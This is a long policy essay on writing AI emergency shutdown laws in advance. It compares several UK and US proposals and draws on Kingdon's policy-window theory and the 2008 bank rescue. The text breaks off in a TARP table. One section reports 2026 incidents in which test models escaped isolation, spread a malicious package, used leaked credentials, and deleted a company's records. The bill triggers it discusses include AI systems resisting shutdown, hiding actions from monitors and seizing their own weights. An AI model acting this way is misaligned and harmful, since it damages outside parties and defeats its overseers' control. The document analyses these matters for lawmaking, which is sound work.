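# Drafting AI emergency laws before a crisis

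## What does it mean to write AI emergency law in advance?

AI emergency law lets a government act quickly against an AI system that has become a serious danger, or against the company that runs it. Current proposals usually do this through a shutdown order, which is a government order to restrict, suspend or switch off an AI system. Legislatures tend to write emergency law after the emergency has started. For AI, some researchers, campaigners and officials want them to write the text in calm conditions, keep it up to date, and pass or activate it when a crisis comes. Governments have long done something similar for war, epidemics and financial collapse.

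AI emergency law "written in advance" can mean anything from a sample bill published by a university to a law, already passed by parliament, that lets a minister disconnect a data centre. Only the passed law gives someone the power to compel others to act in an emergency.

### The basic legal terms

Most countries make law in two layers. Primary legislation consists of the Acts that a legislature passes, and secondary legislation consists of the detailed rules, such as regulations and orders, that ministers or agencies make under those Acts. Secondary legislation is much faster to make, since a minister can sign an order in an afternoon. But ministers can order only what an Act already allows, and in most systems a court can quash an order that goes further. This makes it tempting to pass Acts that settle very little and leave ministers to fill in the rest. British parliamentarians call these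 skeleton bills, and the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Legislative standards* has a section on them.

An emergency power also needs a trigger, which consists of a condition and a named official's finding that the condition has been met. "An AI system is operating outside its developer's control" is a condition, but it cannot bring the power into use until a particular person has the job of deciding whether it is true. Drafters often specify the condition and leave the rest vague. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that American proposals for AI "kill switches" leave it dangerously unclear who activates them, what they shut off and when that is justified.

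A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Someone drafting an emergency law in advance has to decide whether to count the time from enactment or from activation. If it runs from enactment, the power may expire before any emergency arrives. If it runs from activation, each use is short, but the dormant power remains in law indefinitely.

Fast-track procedure means passing a bill in hours or days by shortening the normal stages of scrutiny. In Britain, the House of Lords Library explains, the bill still goes through every stage in both Houses. The Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* gives normal gaps between stages that add up to about ten weeks, including two weeks before a bill's first main debate in the Commons and 14 days before committee in the Lords. By contrast, the House of Lords Constitution Committee's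 2009 report *Fast-track Legislation* lists the bills that governments had hurried through since 1974, and it treats one day in the Commons as the default, noting only the exceptions.

American lawyers use the same phrase differently, to mean timetables that Congress has written into statutes beforehand for particular kinds of measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Expedited or “Fast-Track” Legislative Procedures* describes these timetables, which often include a deadline for the committee. Some give Congress perhaps 30 or 60 days to disapprove an action by the executive. An AI statute could use such a timetable to force an early vote on a shutdown order.

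### Four forms of preparation

A model law is a text that anyone can write and publish for legislatures to copy or adapt. It has no legal force of its own. Because it has to suit many countries, it uses general terms such as "the competent authority" where an actual statute would name a ministry.

A prepared draft bill is complete and written for one legal system. It names the actual ministry, fits the country's existing Acts and courts, and lacks only the votes to pass. It may be kept in a ministry's files or be publicly before a committee.

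A prepared regulation or order is the equivalent, in secondary legislation, of an unpassed bill. Its text is finished but unsigned, and it is useful only where an existing Act already gives someone the power to sign it. The term "prepared draft" covers both, since neither is in force.

An enacted standby power is one that the legislature has already approved but that goes unused until a stated condition is met. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July 2026, is a prepared draft today and would become a standby power if Congress passed it.

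### One incident, four starting points

Suppose a developer in a country with a British-style parliament discovers that one of its frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) has copied itself onto servers at three outside hosting companies, and that the copies are running. The developer asks the companies to disconnect the servers. Two agree, but the third refuses because the account is paid up and it fears a lawsuit from the customer. The government now wants to compel that company to disconnect its servers and keep the disks as evidence.

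If the government has only a model law, its lawyers must start on Monday by adapting a document that someone else wrote. They must decide which minister holds the power, fit the penalties and appeals to national law, and check for conflicts with existing Acts. Ministers must then adopt the result as policy. This would probably take days, even with everyone working through the night, before the bill could reach parliament. The bill must then pass both Houses and receive formal assent before the official can make the finding and the order can go to the hosting company.

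If a draft bill has already been prepared and adapted, a determined government might have an Act by midweek. Someone still has to check the text against the facts, because a bill written for a developer that refuses to switch off its own model may give no power over a hosting company. Parliament also has to agree to both the timetable and the bill. Even then, the Act may not be enough on its own, because many Acts need secondary legislation before they take effect. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, rules requiring companies to keep a means of shutdown would be due 90 days after enactment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

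A prepared order could be in force on Monday afternoon. The minister's lawyers confirm that the parent Act covers the case, the minister signs, and parliament approves before or afterwards as that Act requires. The risk is that the parent Act may fit AI poorly, because a legislature probably wrote it with telephone networks or arms exports in mind. Orders under such Acts can have unexpected effects, whether or not they were drafted beforehand. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department put export controls on two new models from the AI company Anthropic, after a report that researchers had got round one model's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department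 lifted the controls later that month.

Under a standby power, nobody has to pass a law during the crisis. The named official collects the evidence, consults whomever the statute requires, makes the finding and signs an order addressed to the hosting company. This could be done within hours. The company may still go to court, and legislators must still draft the statute to cover hosting companies, but they do that before the crisis. None of the four forms helps much if the third host is abroad, because an order from one government has little force on another's territory. This is one reason to want several countries to adopt the same model law.

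### Kingdon's policy window

The usual explanation for why a finished text matters so much, even though lawyers can write quickly when they have to, comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* studied how issues rise and fall in Washington. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe his theory as three largely separate streams of activity. In the first, problems compete for officials' attention. In the second, specialists inside and outside government work on solutions, often with no particular problem in view. In the third, politics changes who holds office and what they want. A policy window is a short period in which the streams can join. A crisis or an accident may open one, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that the efforts of "policy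 entrepreneurs", people who invest years in promoting a favoured change, may also do so.

The argument for preparation is that attention jumps between issues quickly, while a workable proposal can take years or decades to mature. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, quotes Kingdon's conclusion that when a policy window opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Successful advocates therefore keep a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon called the work done during the wait "softening up". In a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, he describes specialists floating ideas, introducing bills, making speeches, amending their drafts after hearing the reactions and floating them again.

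Writers on AI have adopted the idea. In a March 2026 report, the London policy institute Chatham House argued that a major AI crisis could break the deadlock in international governance, but that the opening would close as attention shifted. It recommended pre-negotiated frameworks that governments could activate rapidly. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the Substack writer gabsherm goes further, arguing that the content of crisis legislation depends almost entirely on proposals, relationships and trusted people already in place, and cites the 2008 US bank rescue as one example.

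Kingdon's theory alone does not support "almost entirely". He studied one political system, and Cairney collects findings from others that fit the theory less well. Legislatures sometimes skip the softening up by importing a solution from abroad, which is the purpose of a model law. Some crises discredit the established ideas along with the people who held them, and then an old draft may be a handicap. In Canada, elections open policy windows more often than anything else, so a drafter who waits only for disasters may miss the most likely opportunity. DeLeo and colleagues add that scholars have applied the framework loosely and without agreed definitions, which makes its many apparent confirmations hard to count. The theory also describes only what governments take up, so being ready helps a bad text as much as a good one.

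### The incidents of 2026

The question became practical in 2026, when several companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic published its own three cases nine days later. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, and Google followed in September. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), the Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a security test in May, in one case by guessing passwords and in the others with credentials it found in a public repository. Google said that the model stopped each time it realised the company was real.

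The fullest account is the assessment Anthropic published in September, after it had found a fourth case. All four began as exercises in which its model, Claude, had to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One version, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Another version confused a real company with the fictional target of the same name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

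Anthropic attributed this to biased reasoning, with the models explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no coordination between models, no concealment and no goals beyond the exercise, so these cases fall well short of a model copying itself onto other people's servers.

For anyone drafting a trigger, the timeline is more troubling than the hacking. The fourth intrusion happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed it. In July the company described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and by September it judged the models' behaviour misaligned. An official required to certify a loss of control in the first week would have relied on an account that the company later withdrew.

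Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Bills usually take longer than that to write, so some of the drafting very probably came before the disclosure. In September two other members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which seeks national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous AI agents inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) describes renewed calls for kill switches after the November elections. But the July bill was still in committee at the end of November, so a shock and a drafted bill had not yet been enough to produce a law.

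### Authorship, ageing, secrecy and haste

If Kingdon is right that having a proposal ready is an advantage, whoever wrote the draft holds much of the power in a crisis. The drafter, who may work for a ministry, a campaign group or an AI company, has already chosen which systems the law covers and who may switch them off, perhaps years before any legislator votes.

The drafter's choices also go out of date. Laws often identify frontier models by a training compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations (FLOP), and a threshold that covers the right models when the law is drafted may cover the wrong ones later. A draft therefore needs an updating mechanism that specifies who revises it, how often and on what evidence.

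A draft emergency law that is kept secret goes through none of the public argument that Kingdon thought made proposals acceptable, and the first outsiders to look for its mistakes will be legislators in the middle of a crisis. Governments are still tempted to keep drafts secret because people can use a published plan for an emergency shutdown to work out how to evade one.

Legislators who take up a pre-drafted law in a crisis will be in a hurry. The Institute for Government warns that fast-tracking leaves less time to deliberate and propose changes, makes legal errors more likely, and gives the executive more power. Drafting in advance ought to reduce the errors, since the drafters have time to think. But it could also make the haste worse if members pass a bill unread because it looks finished.

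## Which AI emergency texts exist, and what would they allow?

Between April 2024 and November 2026, at least nine proposals for AI emergency powers appeared in Britain and the United States. They differ in what they would let a government do, and even more in how finished they are. Congress could vote on the AI Kill Switch Act as it stands. Another proposal is an outline, and its sponsors are still asking for comments on what the law should contain. In a crisis, lawyers could use the outline to see roughly what the politicians wanted, but they would still have to write every clause.

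### The texts in statutory language

The oldest text is a model act that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published in April 2024. Congress has not enacted it. According to a summary reproduced in *RTFB*, by the Substack writer thezvi, emergency powers against imminent AI threats are one part of a much larger law that also covers hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and whistleblower protection. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, argued that AI companies lack the incentives to deal with the risk fully and that the government must be prepared to intervene. Most later texts also put their emergency powers inside a permanent system of regulation.

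The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, does this as a British bill. It has 42 sections, including a short title dated 2026. Its main aim is to ban superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round human authorities such as the armed forces and the police. The emergency powers are in a part on enforcement, alongside inspections and orders to preserve evidence. The draft has no bill number or sponsoring member, so it is a campaign document that a minister or an MP could adopt.

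Anyone who wanted to use the bill would need to proofread it first. Section 20 sets the fine for "an offence under section 13(7)", but section 13(7) only obliges the Home Secretary to review a document. The drafters presumably meant section 13(9), which makes it an offence to fail to take prescribed precautions. Another cross-reference points to section 36 for a definition that is in section 35. A court might correct these errors, but a company facing the fine would argue about them, and members with one day to debate the bill could easily miss them.

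The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a complete bill formally before a legislature. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July. The copy on Lieu's website carries a printing stamp of 13 July, so a full draft existed eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page on a bill-tracking service, lists it as H.R. 9917, in committee, with no recorded votes. Lieu had twelve cosponsors by 19 October, ten of them Democrats. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce it again.

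In May 2026 a group of British MPs proposed a much smaller text, an amendment on shutting down data centres. An amendment takes effect only if Parliament accepts it and then passes the bill it amends, and backbenchers often propose one mainly to make a minister state the government's position. One advantage of targeting data centres is that the operator can cut the power even if the model's developer is abroad or refuses to cooperate. But a large data centre usually serves many customers, so switching it off would also stop any bank or hospital systems running there.

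### The recommendations and the outline

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published 34 proposals for a UK AI bill in September 2025. According to a law firm's summary, Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre found that the government lacks the powers to intervene in a crisis and that existing safeguards, which rely heavily on AI companies' voluntary commitments, are "imperfect and fragile". It modelled its proposals on Britain's approach to biological security. They would let ministers obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would take part in regular tests of the country's readiness. TIME suggested that the report could become a model for legislation in other countries with limited jurisdiction. At the time, the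 government had not published the text of the British bill that the report was meant to influence, or announced its scope or a date for consultation.

California's proposals carry more weight because they come from a government. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations followed on 18 November (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). They would allow the state to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations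 Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Independent testing would apply at every stage from training to deployment.

Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, but the recommendations still have to become a bill. The drafters will need to define what "shutdown" covers. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) presents the power as a way to stop releases, but switching off a model that millions of people already use needs different clauses from blocking one before launch.

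A day after California, three members of Congress, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released the outline of the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence). The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a broad federal law that would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier model developers, with civil penalties for violations. The law would also contain "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger protections. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text, so there is no bill yet.

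The table compares six proposals directed at AI companies. A dash means the published announcement or summary gives no terms on that point.

| Text | Trigger | Who decides | What can be ordered | How long | Review | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy model act (2024) | Imminent AI threat | The administration | — | — | — | Civil and criminal liability |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposals (2025) | Acute incident or crisis | The government | Supplying information, acting as directed, restricting access to models | — | — | — |
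| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, emergency direction | A dangerous skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that puts national security at material risk | Home Secretary | Stopping or changing an activity, stopping use of systems or equipment, other necessary steps | Up to 6 months, renewable | Statement to Parliament at each renewal | Up to 2 years in prison, a fine, or both |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | A "covered incident" has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Proportionate action, up to full shutdown | No limit stated | Petition within 48 hours, appeals court within 60 days | Up to $20 million a day |
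| California recommendations (18 November 2026) | Emergency involving a dangerous model | The state | Immediate shutdown | — | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act outline (19 November 2026) | Serious and immediate danger | Federal government | Stopping the model | — | "Due process" | Civil penalties |

### What would set the powers off?

The AI Kill Switch Act has the most detailed trigger. It lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of covered incident has occurred. In the first, an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the third, it does something that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario",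 in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without authorisation, or gains access to its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

Only one of the four requires deaths or damage, so the Secretary would not have to wait for a disaster. But the incident must already have happened, so convincing evidence that a model is about to escape would not be enough for an order. The bill lists "credible risk" among the things for the Secretary to consider when writing rules on what shutdown equipment companies must have, but that passage gives no power to issue orders.

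The incident must also take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". On the most natural reading, this condition would have prevented the Secretary from ordering anything in response to the best-documented AI break-ins of 2026. In those intrusions, which Anthropic disclosed, the company's model was undergoing a structured test and pursuing the test's goal. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an environment with an accidental internet connection was not controlled. The company's lawyer would point to "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

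That is awkward for the sponsors, because Lieu gave the "unauthorized hacks of other companies" as the reason for urgency in an August interview, reported in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The printing stamp shows that the drafters had fixed their definition before those hacks became public, which may explain the mismatch. Exempting tests must have looked harmless then, since the point of a test is to provoke bad behaviour safely.

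The ControlAI draft would let the Home Secretary issue an emergency direction based on what an AI system is able to do, even if the system has not done it and the company has broken no rule. The draft names four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. The Home Secretary must reasonably believe that one of these skills "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary to prevent or limit that risk.

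The 2026 intrusions would have been substantial evidence under that test. The draft defines the first skill as the capability to gain unauthorised access to information systems independently, meaning with no more than nominal human involvement, and the models very nearly did that. A Home Secretary who also saw a material risk to the United Kingdom could have acted on the first disclosure, without deciding whether the model had disobeyed anyone. The drawback is the word "approaching", which has no measurable meaning. A minister who wanted to act could describe almost any frontier model as approaching a dangerous level of some skill.

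The draft also has a narrower enforcement power, the suspension notice. To issue one, the Home Secretary must believe that someone has broken the Act or is likely to, and that letting the activity continue creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The emergency direction covers dangers that arise before any breach.

Anthropic has proposed a federal bill with a much higher threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* puts it at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "on the line". This is five times the deaths and ten times the damage in the AI Kill Switch Act, although "on the line" suggests that a threatened loss would be enough. The SAFE AI sponsors' phrase "serious and immediate danger" also covers harm that has not yet happened. So far it appears in a press release, and the drafters will have to decide how serious and immediate the danger must be and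 whose assessment of it a court should accept.

### Who decides, and who can receive an order?

The AI Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. Under the FRONTIER Act, another 2026 proposal, the Secretary of Commerce would issue emergency orders, and Anthropic's proposal also gives the power to Commerce. To combine these American texts into a crisis bill, Congress would first have to decide which department was in charge. ControlAI gives the decision to the Home Secretary alone. A public authority may exercise the enforcement powers on the Home Secretary's behalf, but the Home Secretary remains responsible.

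The deciding official also needs to find out that something has happened. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has up to 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it, which is a very long time if a model is copying itself onto new servers. The Secretary may investigate and demand documents without waiting for the report, but only if something has already aroused suspicion. The FRONTIER Act would be faster in one respect. It would give licensed outside assessors 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

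The AI Kill Switch Act covers few companies. It applies to AI systems whose training and development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. A company is covered only if it meets three conditions: it operates such a system or builds one into its own system, it offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Systems that a company operates or offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary must revise the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

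These thresholds would spare small firms the cost of compliance, which is evidently their purpose, but they measure size and sales, while an emergency power should depend on danger. A well-funded new laboratory could train an exceptionally capable model and remain outside the Act until it had a full year of large revenue. A model that a company used only internally is a harder case. The company might already be a covered entity because of its public products, but its lawyers could argue that the Act reaches only technology that the company offers to others and earns money from. Since a model may be at its least predictable before release, the drafters should state explicitly whether the Act covers internal use.

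A hosting company that refused to disconnect a copied model would very probably escape too. It would not have earned $500 million from the model or sold access to it, so the Secretary could order only the developer, who would no longer control the copy. The ControlAI draft might reach the host, because an emergency direction may go to a person who has "developed or operated" the system, and the Home Secretary could try to argue that a host operates what runs on its machines. The draft would also require anyone who supplies computing power to report a suspicion that a customer is using it for an offence under the Act. The MPs' amendment is right to start with data centres in this emergency, because the person who controls the building can end the incident.

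The British draft also leaves a gap for foreign companies. Its offences apply only where a substantial part of the activity takes place in the United Kingdom, or where someone directs such activity from elsewhere. The Home Secretary could send an American developer a direction about a model running wholly in American data centres, but the developer would commit no offence by ignoring it.

### What could the government order?

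An order under the AI Kill Switch Act must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The Secretary may order the company to stop inference (running the model to produce answers), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down. The list is not exhaustive, so milder orders are also possible. The rules on shutdown equipment may provide for slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version. That last measure could matter a great deal because a power company that depends on a model, for example, would need a replacement when the model stops.

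The list omits training. A company could obey an order to stop inference and end users' access but keep training a more capable successor. The Secretary could perhaps forbid this as another "proportionate" action, but the company could reasonably argue that the Act covers only the system involved in the incident. The ControlAI draft addresses this directly by letting the Home Secretary order a person to stop any specified activity or stop using specified equipment. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would also cover work done before a model has any users.

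The American bill does more than the British draft to ensure that an order can be carried out. Companies would have to keep the means of shutting down their systems ready at all times, under rules due within 90 days of enactment. After an order, they would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify its users as far as practicable, and confirm that they had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify this by inspection or a technical audit. Chatham House argued more generally in March that governments must invest in the technical tools for responding to an AI crisis before one occurs, including shutdown protocols and ways to distribute patches.

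Preserving a dangerous model's weights as evidence also preserves the model. The British draft lets the Home Secretary issue a preservation notice when investigators may need the material. If a court later convicts someone of developing or running a superintelligence, it must confiscate the weights, code and hardware involved and order their destruction, unless investigators still need them.

### How long would an order last, and who could challenge it?

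An order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no time limit, and the Secretary does not have to review it or lift it when the company has fixed the fault. An emergency direction in the ControlAI draft lasts for six months at most. The Home Secretary can renew it for six months at a time, but must first review whether the conditions still hold and lay a statement of reasons before Parliament. Renewal does not require a vote, and there is no limit on the number of renewals. Neither text has a sunset clause for the power itself.

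The American appeal procedure is quick, and it favours the government. If the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to petition for reconsideration. The petition "does not stay such order", so the model remains off while the Secretary considers it. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal, so a company that petitioned at the deadline would know the outcome by the following Monday.

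The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order, if it filed within 60 days. The bill's rule against a stay covers only the petition to the Secretary, so judges could presumably still use their ordinary powers to suspend an order while they heard the case. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. For a company whose main product has been switched off, the decision on suspension may matter more than a final judgment months later.

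Only the company that received the order can use this procedure. A hospital whose software runs on the model should get notice of the order, but it has no right to be heard. Its best protection comes before any order is issued, because the rules on shutdown equipment must take account of the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The Secretary must send Congress a report on each order but has no deadline for doing so.

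The British draft contains no appeal against an emergency direction. A company would have to use judicial review, the ordinary procedure by which courts decide whether a minister acted lawfully. In its challenge, it could draw on the grounds and the evidence or assessment that the direction must set out, and on the Home Secretary's duty to consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. Parliament might be told nothing for the first six months, since the duty to lay a statement begins with the first renewal. An Act meant for emergencies ought to require a statement within days, which would not delay the direction.

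### What happens to a company that refuses?

The American penalties would be civil fines of up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and up to $20 million a day for a violation of the emergency provisions. At the maximum rate, a company that only just met the $500 million revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the technology in 25 days. A much larger company might tolerate the fines, particularly if it expected to win in court. The Secretary can impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, which would be too late to stop the violation. To force compliance sooner, the Secretary would have to refer the violation to the Attorney General, who can sue.

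ControlAI relies on criminal law. Refusing an emergency direction without a reasonable excuse would be punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. A person who is partly responsible for a company's offence is treated as having committed it too, unless they can prove a defence, so an executive who decided to keep a model running could be prosecuted personally. That is likely to deter executives more than a fine that the shareholders pay.

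The draft's heaviest penalties are for developing or running a superintelligence. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with further daily fines if the offence continued. The same penalties would apply to intentional work on automated AI research, which means having AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research with material autonomy. The draft would be much harder to get through Parliament than a modest emergency measure, because it would also criminalise a line of research.

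### Texts for now and texts for a crisis

As far as their sponsors' statements show, all six proposals in the table were meant to be enacted soon, not held in reserve for a crisis. Lieu wanted his bill passed in 2026. The British think tank wrote its proposal for an AI bill that it expected the government to introduce, and Becerra has promised to act in January. But a bill that fails one year could still be taken up the next, so it is worth asking how each would perform if a legislature passed it during an emergency.

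The AI Kill Switch Act would work reasonably well if Congress passed it during a crisis. The power to issue orders has no delayed start, and the Act defines incidents, systems and companies itself, so the Secretary could in principle use that power on the day the President signed it. The duty to maintain shutdown equipment would come too late for that crisis. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes that duty first, which makes sense because the duty is useful only if Congress enacts it early.

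If Parliament passed the ControlAI draft during a crisis, the government could not use its emergency powers right away. Section 40 brings the Act into force three months after royal assent, with no exception for those powers. Even then, the Home Secretary could not give an emergency direction until regulations specified the four precursor skills, because the trigger depends on them. These choices are sensible in a permanent scheme, where companies need notice of new duties. A parliamentary lawyer could solve both problems in an afternoon by bringing the emergency sections into force at royal assent and writing the four skills into the Act itself. It would be far better to do this before a crisis.

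The draft's requirement for plans and rehearsals suits preparation particularly well. Within six months of royal assent, the Home Secretary would have to prepare plans for responding to a dangerous AI system, covering the use of the enforcement powers, the roles of the armed forces and police, and the continuity of government. Officials would rehearse all or part of the plans every six months. Such a rehearsal might well have exposed the problem of the uncooperative hosting company.

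California could also lose time, because an ordinary state law passed during 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. For the shutdown power to take effect sooner, legislators would need to pass it as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Newsom's recommendations, the SAFE AI outline and the British think tank's proposals would give drafters a useful start in an emergency, but someone would still have to turn them into clauses.

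### Does any government hold a prepared bill?

No government is publicly known to hold a complete AI emergency bill in reserve. The American bills come from individual members of Congress, and the most finished British text comes from a campaign group. California's government has come closest. Its agencies have worked on emergency shutdown powers under the governor's order, but in November it published recommendations rather than a bill. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was still urging the British government to acquire emergency powers, which suggests that it knew of no bill ready to provide them.

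This finding rests on public English-language sources, mostly British and American, so it should carry limited weight. Parliamentary records do not include drafts in a ministry's files, and a government that had one might prefer not to publicise it. A text prepared in Beijing, Seoul or Brussels could easily go unnoticed unless someone reported it abroad. Officials may also have prepared something that nobody would call an AI bill, such as an unsigned order under an existing telecommunications or national security law.

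## Does having a text ready change what gets passed?

The case for preparing an AI bill rests on the historical claim that legislatures in a crisis mostly pass what somebody had already written. gabsherm's post makes this claim most strongly, presenting it as a consistent pattern with three American examples: the 2008 bank rescue, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. The post leaves detailed case studies for later, but the records of those three laws are already enough to test the claim fairly well.

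*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), makes a more cautious version of the claim, mostly about agreements between states. It argues that crises speed up the use of existing mandates, forums and procedures but rarely create them from scratch. Governments should therefore have "off-the-shelf" agreements, meaning treaties or amendments that officials draft in calm conditions and keep until an emergency makes them politically possible. The paper sets three conditions for these agreements. States must settle the scope, the main obligations, the wording and the general approach to compliance in advance. The text should be modular, so that governments can pick the parts that match the crisis and amend them later. Existing bodies must also be ready to enforce it.

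The proposal lets states put off the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty each state gives up, until they approve the agreement. That makes drafting easier, but if approval comes during a crisis, states will have to settle those questions when they have the least time. Chatham House also accepts that governments will use a draft only if they have the political will when a crisis comes.

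Most of Chatham House's historical evidence concerns factors other than having a text ready. It studied the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, which it picked for their variety, and it counts the pandemic response as a failure. It credits the success of the 2008 response to four conditions: the harm fell on all the major powers alike, capable institutions already existed, experts understood the cause, and a few officials had the authority to act. It does not list a finished draft among them. A government that followed this lesson might well fund an AI safety institute before funding work on a bill.

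### The bank rescue of 2008

The Treasury wrote a list of options in the spring and a three-page bill in September for what became the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion bank rescue. According to gabsherm, Congress built TARP largely around a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis, but this confuses the two documents.

Swagel (2009), who had been a senior economist at the Treasury, describes writing the spring memo, which became known as the "Break the Glass" plan, with his colleague Neel Kashkari after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March. Under the plan, the government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure them, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a public guarantee. The memo went through more than a dozen versions in March and April as officials discussed it with the Federal Reserve,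 the US central bank. In Marketplace's *The man in charge of TARP* (2018), Kashkari recalled it as ten pages with "No details just concepts". Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, thought it reasonable but saw no chance that Congress would agree, so they set it aside. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), three other Treasury officials, add in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that their colleagues feared asking for the powers because a refusal might set off the collapse they wanted to prevent.

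Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Treasury and Fed staff worked late into the night of the 17th, Paulson and Bernanke went to congressional leaders on the 18th, and the Treasury sent its bill on Saturday the 20th. The bill's wording also suggests that it was drafted that week. Murphy and Webel (2008), in *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability*, quote a clause that limits purchases to assets issued on or before 17 September. Somebody could have added that date to an older draft, but neither of the two people who wrote the memo mentions an earlier draft, and both describe the spring work as a set of options.

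| Stage | Amount | What the Treasury could buy | Checks on the Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo, March–April 2008 | $500 billion | Bad assets or bank shares, with insurance and refinancing as other options | Not drafted |
| First bill, 20 September | $700 billion | Mortgage-related assets | Reports to Congress; no review by courts |
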